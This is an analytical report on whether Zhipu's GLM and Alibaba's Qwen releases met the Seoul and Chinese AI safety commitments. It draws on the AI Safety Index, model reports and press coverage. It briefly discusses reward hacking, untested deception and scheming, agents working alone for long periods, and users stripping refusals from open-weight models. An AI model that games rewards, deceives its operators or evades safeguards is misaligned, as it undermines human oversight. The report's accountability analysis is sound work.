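If a Zhipu model document is classed as "nothing" or "capability score only", the relevant Seoul commitment is clause VII, on transparency, read together with clauses I and II. Before alleging a breach, a critic should check whether Zhipu covered the point in a safety framework and whether one of clause VII's exceptions could apply. A document classed as "testing reported" goes a long way towards satisfying clause I, but it does not address clause II if it gives no threshold. Outsiders can tell whether a developer applied clause IV, on halting, only if the developer ties its tests to a decision.

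The same category, "Nothing", is much weaker evidence about Alibaba or DeepSeek, because neither promised to publish test results. A Qwen technical report in this category has a gap in disclosure, but that gap is relevant to Commitment V only after the reader has also searched Alibaba's service agreements and other public documents.

### A cyber score and a cyber risk assessment

CyberGym is a public benchmark that tests whether an AI system can find vulnerabilities in real open-source software. In the *GLM-5* report, Zhipu gives its model a score of 43.2%, compared with 23.5% for GLM-4.7 and 50.6% for Claude Opus 4.5. Zhipu lists the score under "Coding" in a table of results and describes it as a significant improvement. The Future of Life Institute recorded the score in its section on cyber risk but added that it was "not related to risk assessment".

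Zhipu released GLM-4.7 on 22 December 2025, so the score nearly doubled in just over seven weeks. This is good news for a company selling a coding assistant, but it also gives anyone assessing risk a reason to find out whether the model could now help carry out an attack. The score alone cannot settle that, so the report belongs in the "capability score only" category on cyber risk.

CyberGym results can inform a risk assessment. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, used a 1,507-task version of the benchmark in its cyber risk assessment of Claude Opus 4.7, alongside hacking puzzles, attempts to exploit the Firefox browser, and testing by the UK AI Security Institute. If Zhipu used the same set of tasks, GLM-5 succeeded on about 650 of them. Unlike Zhipu, Anthropic explained what its results meant for risk.

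OpenAI, which signed the Seoul commitments, went further in its card for GPT-5.5. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, the cyber tests included:

- professional-level hacking puzzles, which had become too easy to measure the model's limits;
- 34 of the 40 challenges in CVE-Bench, which OpenAI ran without giving the model the source code;
- 15 simulated networks, which the model had to attack from start to finish, with 16 trials;
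- an open-ended search for ways to attack widely used, well-defended software, including browsers.

The security firm Irregular and government testers from the US and UK ran further evaluations. OpenAI tested a version close to the one it launched and another that refused fewer requests.

OpenAI then applied its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, and classified GPT-5.5's cyber capability as "High", below the top level, "Critical". OpenAI said the model fell short of Critical because it could not independently produce a complete, working attack on well-defended real-world targets. The classification also determined which safeguards OpenAI applied, which puts the GPT-5.5 card in the "testing tied to a release decision" category for cyber risk. OpenAI also treated the later GPT-5.6 models as High and added safeguards to match.

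For GLM-5's score to become part of a comparable assessment, Zhipu would need to add several things:

- The harm it was testing for. Helping an unskilled criminal break into a hospital's network is a different danger from speeding up the work of an expert team.
- Tests of more than one stage of an attack. Finding a flaw in a program does not show that a model can use it to take over a network.
- A serious attempt to find the model's limits, including a version that rarely refuses. This is essential for an open-weight model like GLM-5.
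- A threshold. It could be a score, but OpenAI's example shows that it can also be a description of what the model must not be able to do.
- A conclusion about whether GLM-5 stayed below the threshold, and what Zhipu did about safeguards and release.

The first three additions would move the document to "testing reported", and the last two would connect the testing to a decision. Zhipu could probably provide all of this in a few pages without publishing a usable attack. Safeguards would be harder, because Zhipu would have to show that GLM-5 is acceptable even after users remove its protections.

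A document in the highest category can still report an unsound decision. OpenAI chose the threshold, ran many of the tests and judged the result. But outsiders can see its reasoning and argue with it, which they cannot do with a score in a coding table.

### How the AI Safety Index codes evidence

The Index is the most convenient place to compare such evidence, but it was not designed to check whether companies keep their pledges. The Future of Life Institute published the latest edition in July 2026, with evidence up to 3 June. Its staff collected public material such as model cards, research papers, benchmark results and news reports, and sent each company a survey. Zhipu was one of five companies that replied. Alibaba and DeepSeek did not, so their entries use only public information.

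The staff sorted the evidence into 37 indicators in six domains. The most useful domain here is risk assessment, which covers the companies' tests for dangerous capabilities, how hard they tried to bring those capabilities out, controlled trials with human users, independent review, outside testing before release, and rewards for reporting flaws. Many entries read "Not Mentioned", which means the staff did not find the practice in their evidence, though the company may still follow it.

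A developer's survey reply can be much stronger evidence than a "Not Mentioned" entry. Zhipu, for example, replied that it had not commissioned any external safety testing before release. That reply doesn't cover what testing Zhipu's own staff did.

Seven independent experts then graded the companies, each in the domains they knew best. They received a summary of Chinese regulation so that they would not judge Chinese companies purely by American and European habits. The Future of Life Institute set no fixed weights for the indicators, so one reviewer could give the most weight to outside testing and another to weapons. The institute averaged their grades and says it keeps the individual ones confidential, so outsiders can't work out exactly why a company received its grade.

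The Index also relies on company statements that the Future of Life Institute acknowledges it cannot independently verify. The institute also acknowledges that poor transparency is hard to distinguish from poor safety practice. The evidence sheets are more useful than the grades for checking a pledge because they lead back to the original documents.

### Where judgements go wrong

The absence of published test results does not prove that a developer ran no tests, and assuming it does is the most common mistake. The omission does count against a company that promised to publish, and it leaves users with no reason to assume that tests took place. But if Zhipu published no biological risk tests, for example, concluding that it ran none would require further evidence, such as a statement from the company or a former employee.

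A relevant score is not always a safety test, though some readers count it as one. A model with a high virology score may be useful to medical researchers, dangerous if misused, or both. Unless the developer discusses the danger, the score shows only that the developer measured the skill. A low score can also mislead if the developer made little effort to get the model's best performance.

Judging a developer by an early version of a document can be unfair. A critic who cites the Index in October 2026, for example, should check whether the company has published anything since 3 June. A developer that adds a safety supplement six months after release deserves credit for the disclosure, but users still lacked the information for those six months. The supplement shows testing before release only if it dates the tests or identifies a pre-launch version of the model as the one tested.

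It is also easy to hold a company to a pledge it did not sign. Readers of the Index can easily make this mistake because its reviewers grade every company against the same standards, whatever it promised. That is a sensible way to compare safety practices, but Alibaba's poor grade for having no safety framework does not mean it broke a promise.

Finally, a hosted service and an open-weight release need separate judgements, even when they share a name. Zhipu can filter requests on its own website, but the GLM-5 report thanks 21 other companies that offer the model, including Amazon and Google, and each can decide what to filter. People who run GLM-5 on their own computers may have no filter. A test of Zhipu's website is therefore weak evidence about the downloaded model. If a researcher strips the refusals from the downloaded model and gets dangerous answers, this does not show that Zhipu's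 website would give them. The record should state which of the two the developer tested, and if the documents are unclear, the reader should not credit the result to both.

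## Zhipu's GLM releases since May 2024

Zhipu signed both pledges, so it has promised more than Alibaba or DeepSeek. It did not keep its most specific promise, to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit in February 2025, and in 2026 it told the Future of Life Institute that it had not published one. It has disclosed very little about the frontier risks of GLM-5, its flagship model in early 2026, although its answers to the institute imply that it ran some kind of safety evaluations.

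### From GLM-4 to GLM-5.3

Zhipu and Tsinghua University published *ChatGLM* (2024), their report on the GLM-4 models, in June 2024, within weeks of the Seoul summit. It covers two versions of GLM-4, labelled 0116 and 0520, as well as the related GLM-4-Air (0605) and GLM-4 All Tools, which automatically determines when to use external tools. The labels appear to be dates, which would put GLM-4 (0520) one day before the Seoul announcement and GLM-4-Air about two weeks after it.

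The GLM-4 generation is a poor test of whether Zhipu kept its promises. When GLM-4-Air came out, Zhipu's safety framework was not due for another eight months, and the Chinese pledge did not exist yet. The promise to assess frontier models before deployment already applied, but Zhipu had had only two weeks to act on it.

Zhipu would still find it hard to argue that it was not a frontier developer at the time. In the report, it rated its latest models on a par with GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and ahead on some tasks, particularly in Chinese. Users also downloaded its open models from Hugging Face more than 10 million times in 2023 alone, and Zhipu could not recall those copies under any later pledge.

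GLM-4.5 is a fairer test because Zhipu released it on 25 July 2025, more than five months after the Seoul deadline and seven months after the Chinese pledge. That date comes from *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI* (2026), a study of how well AI models can identify a text's author, which also dates GLM-5.1 to 7 April 2026 and GLM-5.3 to 18 August 2026. GLM-4.7 and GLM-5 came out between GLM-4.5 and GLM-5.1. Zhipu also develops more specialized models. *GLM-5V-Turbo* (2026), a technical report from April, describes one for multimodal agents, which work with images and other material as well as text.

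Under Commitment II of the Chinese pledge, Zhipu should have red-teamed each release from GLM-4.5 onwards. GLM-5.3 came out six months after GLM-5 and needs a separate check, because a gap in GLM-5's documentation is not evidence about the later model.

### What Zhipu reports about GLM-5

GLM-5 deserves the closest look, partly because the Future of Life Institute examined it in detail and Zhipu presents it as a rival to the best American models. In the *GLM-5* report, Zhipu says the model's average score on eight benchmarks is about 20% higher than GLM-4.7's, comparable to those of Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, and higher than Gemini 3 Pro's. Zhipu also reports that GLM-5 was the first open-weight model to score 50 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines ten evaluations. If these claims are right, GLM-5 was a frontier model under the Seoul definition at release.

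Much of the report covers how Zhipu trained GLM-5 to work on its own for long periods. The company built more than 10,000 practice environments from real software problems in thousands of code repositories, spanning nine programming languages, and added thousands of command-line tasks. On Vending-Bench 2, in which a model runs a simulated vending machine business for a year, GLM-5 finished with $4,432, the best result among open models.

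These abilities are useful to Zhipu's customers, but someone assessing frontier risk would also want to examine them. An agent that can repair unfamiliar software without supervision may also be able to find ways to attack it, and people may struggle to supervise a model that pursues a goal over many steps. Zhipu writes in the report that coding agents can already write code for hours without help and will probably take on longer and broader tasks. In that passage, it responds by introducing two performance benchmarks for long tasks. An assessor would also ask how much independence is too much, and what safeguards a model with that much independence would need.

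The GLM-5 report's use of "alignment" could mislead a reader looking for safety information. In discussions of loss of control, the word usually means that a model's goals match those of the people responsible for it. Zhipu describes the later stages of training as a "progressive alignment strategy", but the human alignment it refers to is largely a matter of style. The company gave GLM-5 examples written by human experts so that its answers would be less wordy and formulaic.

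Zhipu also discusses reward hacking, in which a model learns to satisfy the scoring system without getting better at the task. Safety researchers study this because a model that cheats in training might also deceive its users. Zhipu treats it as a problem of training quality and tries to reduce it by combining three kinds of scoring. The passage describes no test of whether the finished model deceives people.

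The report also lists Zhipu's aims for the last of its three stages of reinforcement learning, in which the model practises and receives scores for its answers. They were correct answers, emotional intelligence, and high quality in tasks such as writing, role-play and translation. The list doesn't include refusing dangerous requests, though Zhipu may have trained GLM-5 to refuse them without describing it there.

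### GLM-5, risk by risk

The Future of Life Institute looked for tests of GLM-5 in five areas of risk and found none that Zhipu had described. It marked automated AI research, scheming, manipulation, controlled trials with human users, and elicitation (a developer's effort to bring out a model's dangerous capabilities) as "Not Mentioned". On cyberattacks, it found only the CyberGym score.

In its entry on biological and chemical weapons, which is harder to interpret, the institute recorded that Zhipu had released the same version of the model that went through the final round of safety evaluations, and added that "Evaluation details are not mentioned". A reader could infer that Zhipu tested GLM-5 for biological risk.

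That reading is too generous, because the claim matches Zhipu's answer to a general survey question about whether the company changed its latest model after the final safety evaluations. The question does not mention biology, and the institute put similar statements about several other companies in the same row. The form also had no option for companies that had run no evaluations. Zhipu could have left the question blank, so its "yes" is some evidence that it ran evaluations, but they could all have been content-safety tests.

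The answer also leaves unclear whether Zhipu finished its evaluations before users had access to the model. Zhipu had already offered GLM-5 to users anonymously as Pony Alpha, and a company that finished its evaluations after such a trial began could truthfully give the same answer.

| Risk | Public information from Zhipu on GLM-5 | Disclosure category |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | A general claim about safety evaluations, which does not mention this risk | Nothing |
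| Cyberattacks | A CyberGym score | Capability score only |
| Automated AI research | General coding scores, but no assessment of AI research | Nothing |
| Loss of control: autonomy | Vending-Bench 2 and other scores on long tasks | Capability score only |
| Loss of control: deception and scheming | Remarks on reward hacking in training, but no test | Nothing |
| Manipulation | None found | Nothing |

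This is a poor record for a company that signed the Seoul commitments. Zhipu could reasonably keep some test results private under clause VII, especially on weapons, but that hardly justifies not telling the public which severe risks it tested for.

The Chinese pledge does not require companies to publish test results, so the gaps in the table do not show that Zhipu broke any of the pledge's six commitments.

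### The missing safety framework

A Seoul signatory with a thin technical report could point critics to its safety framework, which might already explain its tests and thresholds. The Future of Life Institute's publications seem at first to conflict on whether Zhipu can do this.

In its 2025 survey, the Future of Life Institute asked companies to choose the best description of their framework. Zhipu chose "Published & Implementation in progress", although the form also had an option for companies that had published nothing. The institute repeated Zhipu's claim in almost the same words in its November 2025 indicator on the Seoul commitments.

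In 2026, Zhipu told the Future of Life Institute the opposite, choosing the survey answer "No official Safety Framework published (yet)". All five companies in the survey answered this question, so the answer is clearly Zhipu's. The institute's entry for Zhipu in the July 2026 Index reads "No Public Safety Framework", and the institute recommends that the company publish one and describe its governance structure.

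The later account is much better supported. Zhipu's denial is strong evidence because a company has little reason to deny having published a document it had promised to publish. METR's index of safety frameworks also listed none for Zhipu shortly after the Paris summit.

The November 2025 indicator only weakly supports the earlier claim. It doesn't name a document, and its wording appears to come directly from Zhipu's survey answer. The institute acknowledged in the same indicator that it relied on survey answers for some of the other companies. The two apparent sources for a published framework are therefore probably the same source.

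Zhipu may not have meant to mislead anyone in 2025. The person who completed the form may have been thinking of an internal policy, or of the Chinese industry commitments, which are public but shared by all the signatories. Zhipu may also have published something and later withdrawn it, though neither the survey answer nor the indicator gives a title. The word "yet" in the 2026 answer is not evidence that Zhipu plans to publish a framework, because the institute wrote the answer options.

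Zhipu therefore missed the Seoul deadline for publishing a framework, and it still had not published one about 16 months later, when the institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026. The exceptions in clause VII do not excuse this, because they cover sensitive details, not a whole framework.

As a result, outsiders cannot tell which severe risks Zhipu considers relevant or what level of risk it would refuse to accept. For example, Zhipu has not said what level of cyber capability would require extra safeguards. Outsiders also cannot check whether Zhipu has kept its promise to halt.

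The Index's table comparing safety frameworks groups Zhipu with DeepSeek and Alibaba and lists only the Chinese commitments for them. It mentions the Seoul commitments only beside Mistral, the French developer. Someone who read only that table could wrongly conclude that Zhipu had never promised to publish a framework.

Other company documents cannot easily supply what is missing. For instance, if Zhipu described its models' dangers to investors in its Hong Kong listing prospectus, that could count as informing the public of risks under the Chinese pledge. The prospectus would meet the Seoul promise only if it also set thresholds for severe risks and explained what Zhipu would do when a model reached them.

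| Release or report | Date | Pledges in force | Published safety framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4 family report | June 2024 | Seoul, since 21 May | Not yet due |
| GLM-4.5 | 25 July 2025 | Both | Overdue |
| GLM-4.7 | 22 December 2025 | Both | Overdue |
| GLM-5 | 12 February 2026 | Both | Overdue |
| GLM-5.1 | 7 April 2026 | Both | Overdue |
| GLM-5V-Turbo report | April 2026 | Both | Overdue |
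| GLM-5.3 | 18 August 2026 | Both | Still overdue on 3 June 2026, the latest date with evidence |

Zhipu released at least four flagship models after the deadline without having published a safety framework. If it has published one since June 2026, it is no longer in breach of its pledge.

### What Zhipu says about its testing

Zhipu made its most specific claim about frontier-risk testing in its response to the Future of Life Institute's 2025 survey. The institute asked about task-specific fine-tuning, in which a developer trains a version of its model to excel at a dangerous task and then measures what it can do. Zhipu replied that it had done this before releasing its current frontier model, and listed biological, chemical, cyber, persuasion and political domains.

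The published table, which has columns for Zhipu, xAI and OpenAI, is awkward to read. The only answer that lists any domains must be Zhipu's, because xAI and OpenAI had replied that they did no testing of this kind.

Tests like these are especially valuable for an open-weight model, which users can retrain. Zhipu deserves some credit if it did this work. However, its answer does not name the model or give a method, a score or a conclusion. It is also unclear what the political tests measured. They could have covered election interference, which is close to a frontier risk, or the political content that Chinese regulators prohibit, which is a content safety issue.

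OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute in 2026 that it had fine-tuned gpt-oss, its open-weight model, on biological and cyber tasks and had published a paper on the findings. Zhipu could do the same without releasing the dangerous versions of its model. So far it has only asserted that it did testing, in its 2025 survey answer rather than in a model document.

Zhipu's 2026 answer on fine-tuning seems to describe much narrower tests. The table has five company columns but only three answers to this question. Answers generally follow the column order, and Zhipu's column is second, after OpenAI's, so the second answer is probably Zhipu's. That answer is "Partial", meaning tests in one or two domains, and the only domain named is deceptive alignment or autonomy.

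If so, Zhipu went from five domains to one and did not repeat its biological, chemical or cyber fine-tuning tests for its 2026 model. That would be a significant step back at a time when its models were becoming much better at finding software vulnerabilities. Zhipu may have tested for those risks in other ways, such as questioning the ordinary model, but it has not described any such tests. The deception or autonomy test would be welcome, since the public record on GLM-5 contains nothing about deception, but Zhipu gave no method or result for it either.

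The answers for the two years compare as follows. "Probably" marks an answer where the 2026 table has fewer answers than columns and their order leaves some doubt about which column the answer belongs to.

| Subject | Zhipu's answer in 2025 | Zhipu's answer in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Published, implementation in progress | None published |
| Released the version that it evaluated | Yes | Yes |
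| Dangerous-task fine-tuning | Biological, chemical, cyber, persuasion, political | Probably deceptive alignment or autonomy only |
| Notifying authorities of an unacceptable risk | Regulator only | Probably regulator only |
| Technical safety staff | Confidential | A "Safety Center" with more than ten technical staff |
| Emergency measures | Four of the five on the form | All five |
| Plan for keeping AGI under control | Exists, but not public | Exists, but not public |

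Zhipu was more open about outside testing in 2026, when it admitted in a survey reply that it had commissioned none before release. The reply could refer to GLM-4.6 or to one of Zhipu's 2026 models. The survey lists GLM-4.6 for Zhipu, but its list was out of date. OpenAI, for example, is listed with GPT-5 but answered about GPT-5.5.

Having no outside testers does not break the Seoul commitments, but lack of time is not a convincing excuse for it. More than seven weeks passed between GLM-4.7 and GLM-5, and again between GLM-5 and GLM-5.1. Two of the surveyed companies that used outside testers gave them continuous access for more than two weeks, which would have fitted into either gap.

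In 2025 Zhipu told the Future of Life Institute that it had a written policy requiring it to inform a regulator promptly if testing showed that a model exceeded its threshold for unacceptable risk, even if it never released the model. The policy does not provide for telling the public. The Seoul commitments allow companies to withhold sensitive details from the public, but the policy has little effect without a threshold, and Zhipu has not published one. If it has an internal threshold, it could publish at least a general description.

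The emergency measures are more substantial. By 2026 Zhipu said it could return a deployed model to an earlier version worldwide within 12 hours, quickly restrict what a model can do, and contact government agencies about particular risks at any hour. It also said it had a formal emergency plan and had held a full live drill in the previous year, which it had not claimed in 2025. The Future of Life Institute credited Zhipu for this work. However, the measures suit a hosted service and would do little about an open-weight model already on other people's computers. Zhipu had adapted GLM-5 to seven families of Chinese chips by its launch, so users could run their own copies on a wide range of hardware.

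Zhipu's disclosure about its safety staff improves its record under the Chinese pledge, which requires a specialised team to assess risks. Zhipu described the Safety Center's work as "immediate product safety", including safety classifiers and the prevention of jailbreaks (attempts to trick a model into ignoring its rules). Companies were asked in the survey to distinguish this work from longer-term research, such as studying how models become misaligned, and Zhipu listed no team for the latter. A product safety team could still run frontier-risk evaluations, but Zhipu did not mention any in its description.

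The institute cannot verify these answers, and the published tables contain at least one apparent mistake, an explanation about Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro in the OpenAI column for 2026. Zhipu's answer on its safety framework is more reliable than most because the institute reached the same conclusion in its own review.

### Zhipu's explanations

Zhipu has given the Future of Life Institute two reasons for keeping some of its safety plans private. In 2025 it said that its models had not yet reached artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that can match people across most intellectual work, so it preferred not to release its plan for keeping AGI safe. In 2026 it said that the field was developing rapidly and that many uncertainties remained about the solutions.

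The first reason is a sensible answer to the institute's question, since a company may not want to publish a plan for technology it has not built. That reason would not justify withholding a safety framework, and Zhipu did not claim that it did. The Seoul commitments apply to frontier models, whether or not anyone considers them AGI. A model could also give a novice real help with a biological weapon while falling well short of human ability in other work.

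Uncertainty is not a good reason to withhold a framework either. Zhipu could have published a short first version with provisional thresholds and revised it later, as the Seoul commitments allow.

A third defence would be that Zhipu follows Chinese regulation and leaves frontier risks to the government. The institute's reviewers attribute this position to Zhipu, DeepSeek and Alibaba, and criticise it as "complete passivity" towards very advanced AI. But they use the same wording for all three companies, so their description is weak evidence of Zhipu's own reasoning, and Zhipu does not make this argument in its survey answers.

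Compliance with Chinese rules would be a weak defence for Zhipu, because they leave much of the subject to companies, and no binding rule that applies to Zhipu requires the tests it promised in Seoul. According to the institute's summary, Shenzhen requires risk assessments for high-risk AI, but its regulation does not apply to Zhipu's models, which come from Beijing. The national AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 discusses nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and calls on developers to test regularly for loss of control, but it is not legally binding.

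Zhipu's leaders seem to take extreme risks seriously. The institute notes that the company's chief executive, Zhang Peng, and chief scientist, Tang Jie, have acknowledged the need to prepare for existential risks and to align superintelligent systems with human interests. However, Zhipu's official communications do not discuss extreme risks. The institute also found Zhipu more transparent than its Chinese peers and credited it with building some safety research into its products.

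## Alibaba's Qwen releases since December 2024

Alibaba signed only the Chinese industry commitments, so it never promised to publish a safety framework or test results. It published results on harmful answers from Qwen2 in July 2024, but none for the Qwen2.5 models that December, around the time it signed. Its safety reporting partly recovered in November 2026, when it made its clearest claims about frontier risk and said its own experts had reviewed Qwen4-Max.

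### Qwen2 and Qwen2.5

The *Qwen2 Technical Report* (2024) has a section on safety and responsibility. The Qwen team collected prompts that tend to get past a model's rules and counted how often its largest model, Qwen2-72B-Instruct, gave a harmful answer. The model did so for 2.4% of the prompts on fraud, 2.5% on privacy, 22.9% on pornography and none on illegal behaviour. It tied with GPT-4 on illegal behaviour and did slightly better in the other three categories. It did much better than Mixtral-8x22B, an open-weight model from Mistral. The team acknowledged that the model still had a lot of room for improvement, especially on pornography.

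This was a content-safety test. The section omits the number of prompts, the names of the languages, and whether "illegal" covered questions about weapons, so the report falls into the "nothing" category for every frontier risk. But it included a result for the model users were downloading, a comparison with two competitors, and an admitted weakness.

The *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024), published five months later, has no such section. The Qwen team used harmlessness as one of six criteria for labelling the data that trained Qwen2.5's reward model, a separate model that scores answers during training. The reward model scored 92.7 for safety on Reward Bench, a public benchmark, slightly behind a competing model's 95.1. This score measures how well the reward model recognises safe answers, not how often Qwen2.5 gives them. The team also warned that a better reward model score does not necessarily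 lead to a better final model.

The Qwen2.5 report also discloses nothing about frontier risk. The 72-billion-parameter model's score on GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions, rose from 42.4 to 49.0, but a single score for several sciences reveals little about the model's ability to help someone build weapons.

The open Qwen2.5 models had been available since September 2024, three months before Alibaba signed the pledge, and the hosted Turbo version has a label dated 1 November. The decline in disclosure therefore began before the pledge, and it would be wrong to call the missing section a breach. The later releases are a better test of whether signing changed anything.

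### Qwen3 to Qwen3.8

Alibaba published a full technical report on Qwen3 in May 2025. Like the Qwen2.5 report, it appears to give benchmark tables on general knowledge, human preferences, mathematics, coding and languages, but to disclose nothing about frontier risk.

Qwen3-Max followed in September 2025 and was larger and more capable. Alibaba Cloud's release post, *Qwen3-Max*, describes a model with over a trillion parameters, whose preview version ranked third on Text Arena, a leaderboard based on users' votes. Such posts are much shorter than technical reports and leave less space for describing tests of any kind.

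The Qwen3.5 generation began in February 2026 with an open-weight model, Qwen3.5-397B-A17B. The Decoder's *Alibaba's free Qwen3.5* reports that Alibaba's published results include a score of 86.7, just behind GPT-5.2's 87.1, on TAU2, a test of how well a model works as an agent. According to *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), the model card for the smaller Qwen3.5-9B cites a release post as its official source.

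Alibaba still wrote some long reports. *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (Han, Yang and colleagues, 2026), published in April, documented one branch of the Qwen3.5 generation.

Alibaba then began to keep more of its best models closed. *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power* notes that Qwen3.7-Max, Qwen3.6-Plus and a preview of Qwen3.6-Max all have closed weights, while two less capable Qwen3.6 models are free to download. Closed weights make safeguards easier to maintain, but outsiders can't examine the model itself, so they depend more on what Alibaba publishes.

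In one demonstration, Qwen3.7-Max worked alone for 35 hours to speed up an attention kernel, a small program that handles a central part of a language model's computation. It made 1,158 tool calls and produced code about ten times faster than a standard version, on hardware that did not appear in its training. AI engineers do this kind of work, so the result is relevant to assessing the risks of automated AI research. *Alibaba Announces Comprehensive Full-Stack AI Upgrade for the Agentic Era*, the company's May 2026 announcement carried by Zawya, presented the long run as a selling point. It also promised controls that keep agents "within defined boundaries", but as a feature of Alibaba's cloud platform. Qwen3.7-Max therefore belongs in the "capability score only" category for autonomy and automated AI research.

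Qwen3.8-Max, released in August 2026, had particularly little documentation at launch. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*, written soon afterward, reports that Alibaba had not yet published a technical report or model card, or disclosed the model's training data or methods, although the model ranked second among open models on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. Alibaba may have published the missing documents since.

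### Qwen4-Max

Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max on 16 November 2026 and made safety a prominent part of the announcement. It described training the model to write more secure code, removing material on cyberattacks from the training data, and reducing chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

The most specific result is for secure coding. Clubic's *Qwen4-Max* reports that the model wrote functions that both worked and were secure in 31.8% of cases, up from 22.0% for Qwen3.8-Max, in a test that gave it no hints about security. This should help Alibaba's customers, although about two-thirds of the functions still failed. The test measures whether Qwen's own code is easy to attack. It is not a frontier-risk evaluation because it doesn't measure whether Qwen can attack other people's code.

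The data filtering is more relevant. Singh (2026) reports in *Alibaba says Qwen4-Max cuts task costs by 60%, boosts cyber safeguards* that Alibaba sorted material by the purpose of the task, keeping material that helps people find and repair vulnerabilities and removing material related to attacks. Filtering has an advantage over training a model to refuse, since users can often remove refusals from an open-weight model but would have to teach it any knowledge it never acquired. However, defensive and offensive knowledge are hard to separate, because attackers also have to find vulnerabilities and defenders often confirm them by writing a small working attack.

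Alibaba said in a statement quoted in ABC Color's *Alibaba presenta su nuevo modelo de IA, Qwen4-Max* (2026) that a review by internal experts had found substantially better cyberdefence capabilities and significantly stronger protection against offensive use. Kiến Thức's *Alibaba phát hành rộng rãi mô hình AI Qwen4-Max* reports that internal evaluations found no evidence that the model could significantly increase users' ability to carry out dangerous tasks. Clubic goes further, reporting that Alibaba's experts believe the model cannot help a malicious user with chemical or biological weapons. Kiến Thức's weaker wording is safer to rely on, because a failure to find evidence depends on how hard the testers looked.

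The press accounts do not report how many experts or tasks these reviews involved, what the scores were, or what counted as a "significant" increase. La Opinión's *Alibaba presenta Qwen4-Max, un modelo de IA con nuevas barreras de seguridad* adds that nobody has independently verified the safety evaluations. The claims about cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons therefore fit the "testing asserted" category. The accounts mention no tests for loss of control, manipulation or automated AI research.

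More detail would be especially useful on chemistry. Singh reports that Alibaba used Qwen4-Max in an experiment on Alzheimer's disease, in which the model made 454 tool calls by itself and designed 24 candidate molecules. A model that can design drugs may also be able to help design toxic substances. Alibaba's experts may have considered this risk and found nothing worrying, but outsiders can't tell whether they tested the model with the tools it used in the experiment.

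According to The Straits Times' *Alibaba unveils new flagship AI model in riposte to US rivals*, Qwen4-Max is closed, but Alibaba plans to release smaller open-weight versions. These smaller models will also need separate evidence.

Pressure from competitors and critics is a more likely cause of the change than the pledge, which Alibaba had signed almost two years earlier, though Alibaba has not given this reason. Kiến Thức reports that two competitors had just announced similar measures: Tencent limited cybersecurity training for its Hy4 model to defence, and Moonshot deliberately reduced the attack capabilities of Kimi K3.1 Pro. The same article cites an October report by SemiAnalysis, a research firm, which found that leading Chinese developers had published safety test results for only about 31 of 857 models (3.6%).

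### Qwen3Guard

In September 2025 Alibaba also released Qwen3Guard, a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe. According to the Qwen team's announcement, Qwen (2025), it is built on Qwen3 and checks users' prompts and a model's responses in English, Chinese and other languages. It gives each text a risk level and a category of harm. A company running a chatbot could use Qwen3Guard to block a request before it reaches the chatbot, or to stop an answer partway through.

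The tool's categories are violence, non-violent illegal acts, sexual content, personal information, suicide and self-harm, unethical acts, politically sensitive topics, copyright violation and, in prompts, attempted jailbreaks. Most are content-safety concerns. The tool may block some requests connected with frontier risk, since instructions for making a weapon would probably count as violence and hacking advice as a non-violent illegal act. It has no category for a model that deceives its operators or resists being shut down.

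Publishing Qwen3Guard is a contribution to safety, especially for people who run open-weight models and need their own filter. But its release does not show how safe Qwen3 or any later Qwen model is, because its scores measure only how well it recognises harmful text.

The tool provides evidence about a model only after someone runs it on that model and publishes the result. *Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing* (2026) reports such results for several Qwen models, using 313 harmful prompts in each of eight languages. Its figures imply that the unmodified Qwen2.5-7B gave unsafe answers to 16 of the prompts in English and 98 in Bengali. Alibaba could produce a similar table for every release at little cost.

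### The Future of Life Institute's credit for Alibaba

In the July 2026 AI Safety Index, the Future of Life Institute marked Qwen 3.5 Max "Not Mentioned" in every area of frontier risk, including scheming and misaligned behaviour. This seems to conflict with the summary, where the institute credits Alibaba with "more transparent disclosure of misalignment propensity than its peers". Misalignment propensity is a model's tendency to pursue goals its operators did not intend.

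The institute does not cite a document or test for the credit, so its basis is unclear. It can't be a private survey answer, because Alibaba did not reply to the survey. The credit is most likely based on evidence other than Alibaba's own tests of Qwen 3.5 Max. In the same sentence, the institute praises Alibaba's "stronger-than-expected benchmark performance", and the Index places its safety benchmarks, such as Stanford's HELM Safety, in a different domain from dangerous-capability tests. A paper about another Qwen model could also be the basis for the credit without changing the entry for Qwen 3.5 Max.

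The word "peers" probably refers to other Chinese developers. The institute praises Anthropic in the same table of highlights for solid evaluations of scheming and misalignment, so it is unlikely to have ranked Alibaba higher on this subject. The reviewers gave Alibaba an F for risk assessment, which suggests they did not regard the disclosure as a substitute for frontier-risk testing.

The two findings can both be right, since one concerns a single model's documentation and the other the company's record. The loss-of-control category for Qwen 3.5 Max should remain "nothing" unless someone identifies a published test of that model. This finding does not cover the open-weight Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, which has its own documents.

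### Commitments II and V

Commitment II requires red-teaming by experts. Alibaba has the staff for this, since the Future of Life Institute says the company's safety strategy involves both the Qwen team and Alibaba's security team. The internal review of Qwen4-Max is evidence that some experts examined that model, but Alibaba's quoted statement does not show that they finished before release.

There is little public evidence that Alibaba either met or breached Commitment II for the releases between Qwen2.5 and Qwen4-Max. The commitment is demanding for Alibaba because skipping the work for even one model would be a breach, and the company released Qwen3.5, several Qwen3.6 models, Qwen3.7-Max and Qwen3.8-Max within about seven months.

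Alibaba also tests Qwen4-Max on Work360, its own benchmark covering 721 specialised fields. This at least partly tests reliability, so it addresses the commitment's priorities for professional fields to some extent.

Alibaba clearly meets the requirement in Commitment V to describe capabilities, since it publishes benchmark results and suggested uses with every launch. It can point to *Model Governance*, a page on its corporate website, for governance measures and potential risks. There, Alibaba lists safety evaluation as a phase of development, prohibits uses such as fraud, terrorism and unauthorised surveillance, and tells users to have a professional review the model's answers on medical, legal and financial matters. The page gives no test results and does not include chemical or biological weapons among the prohibited uses.

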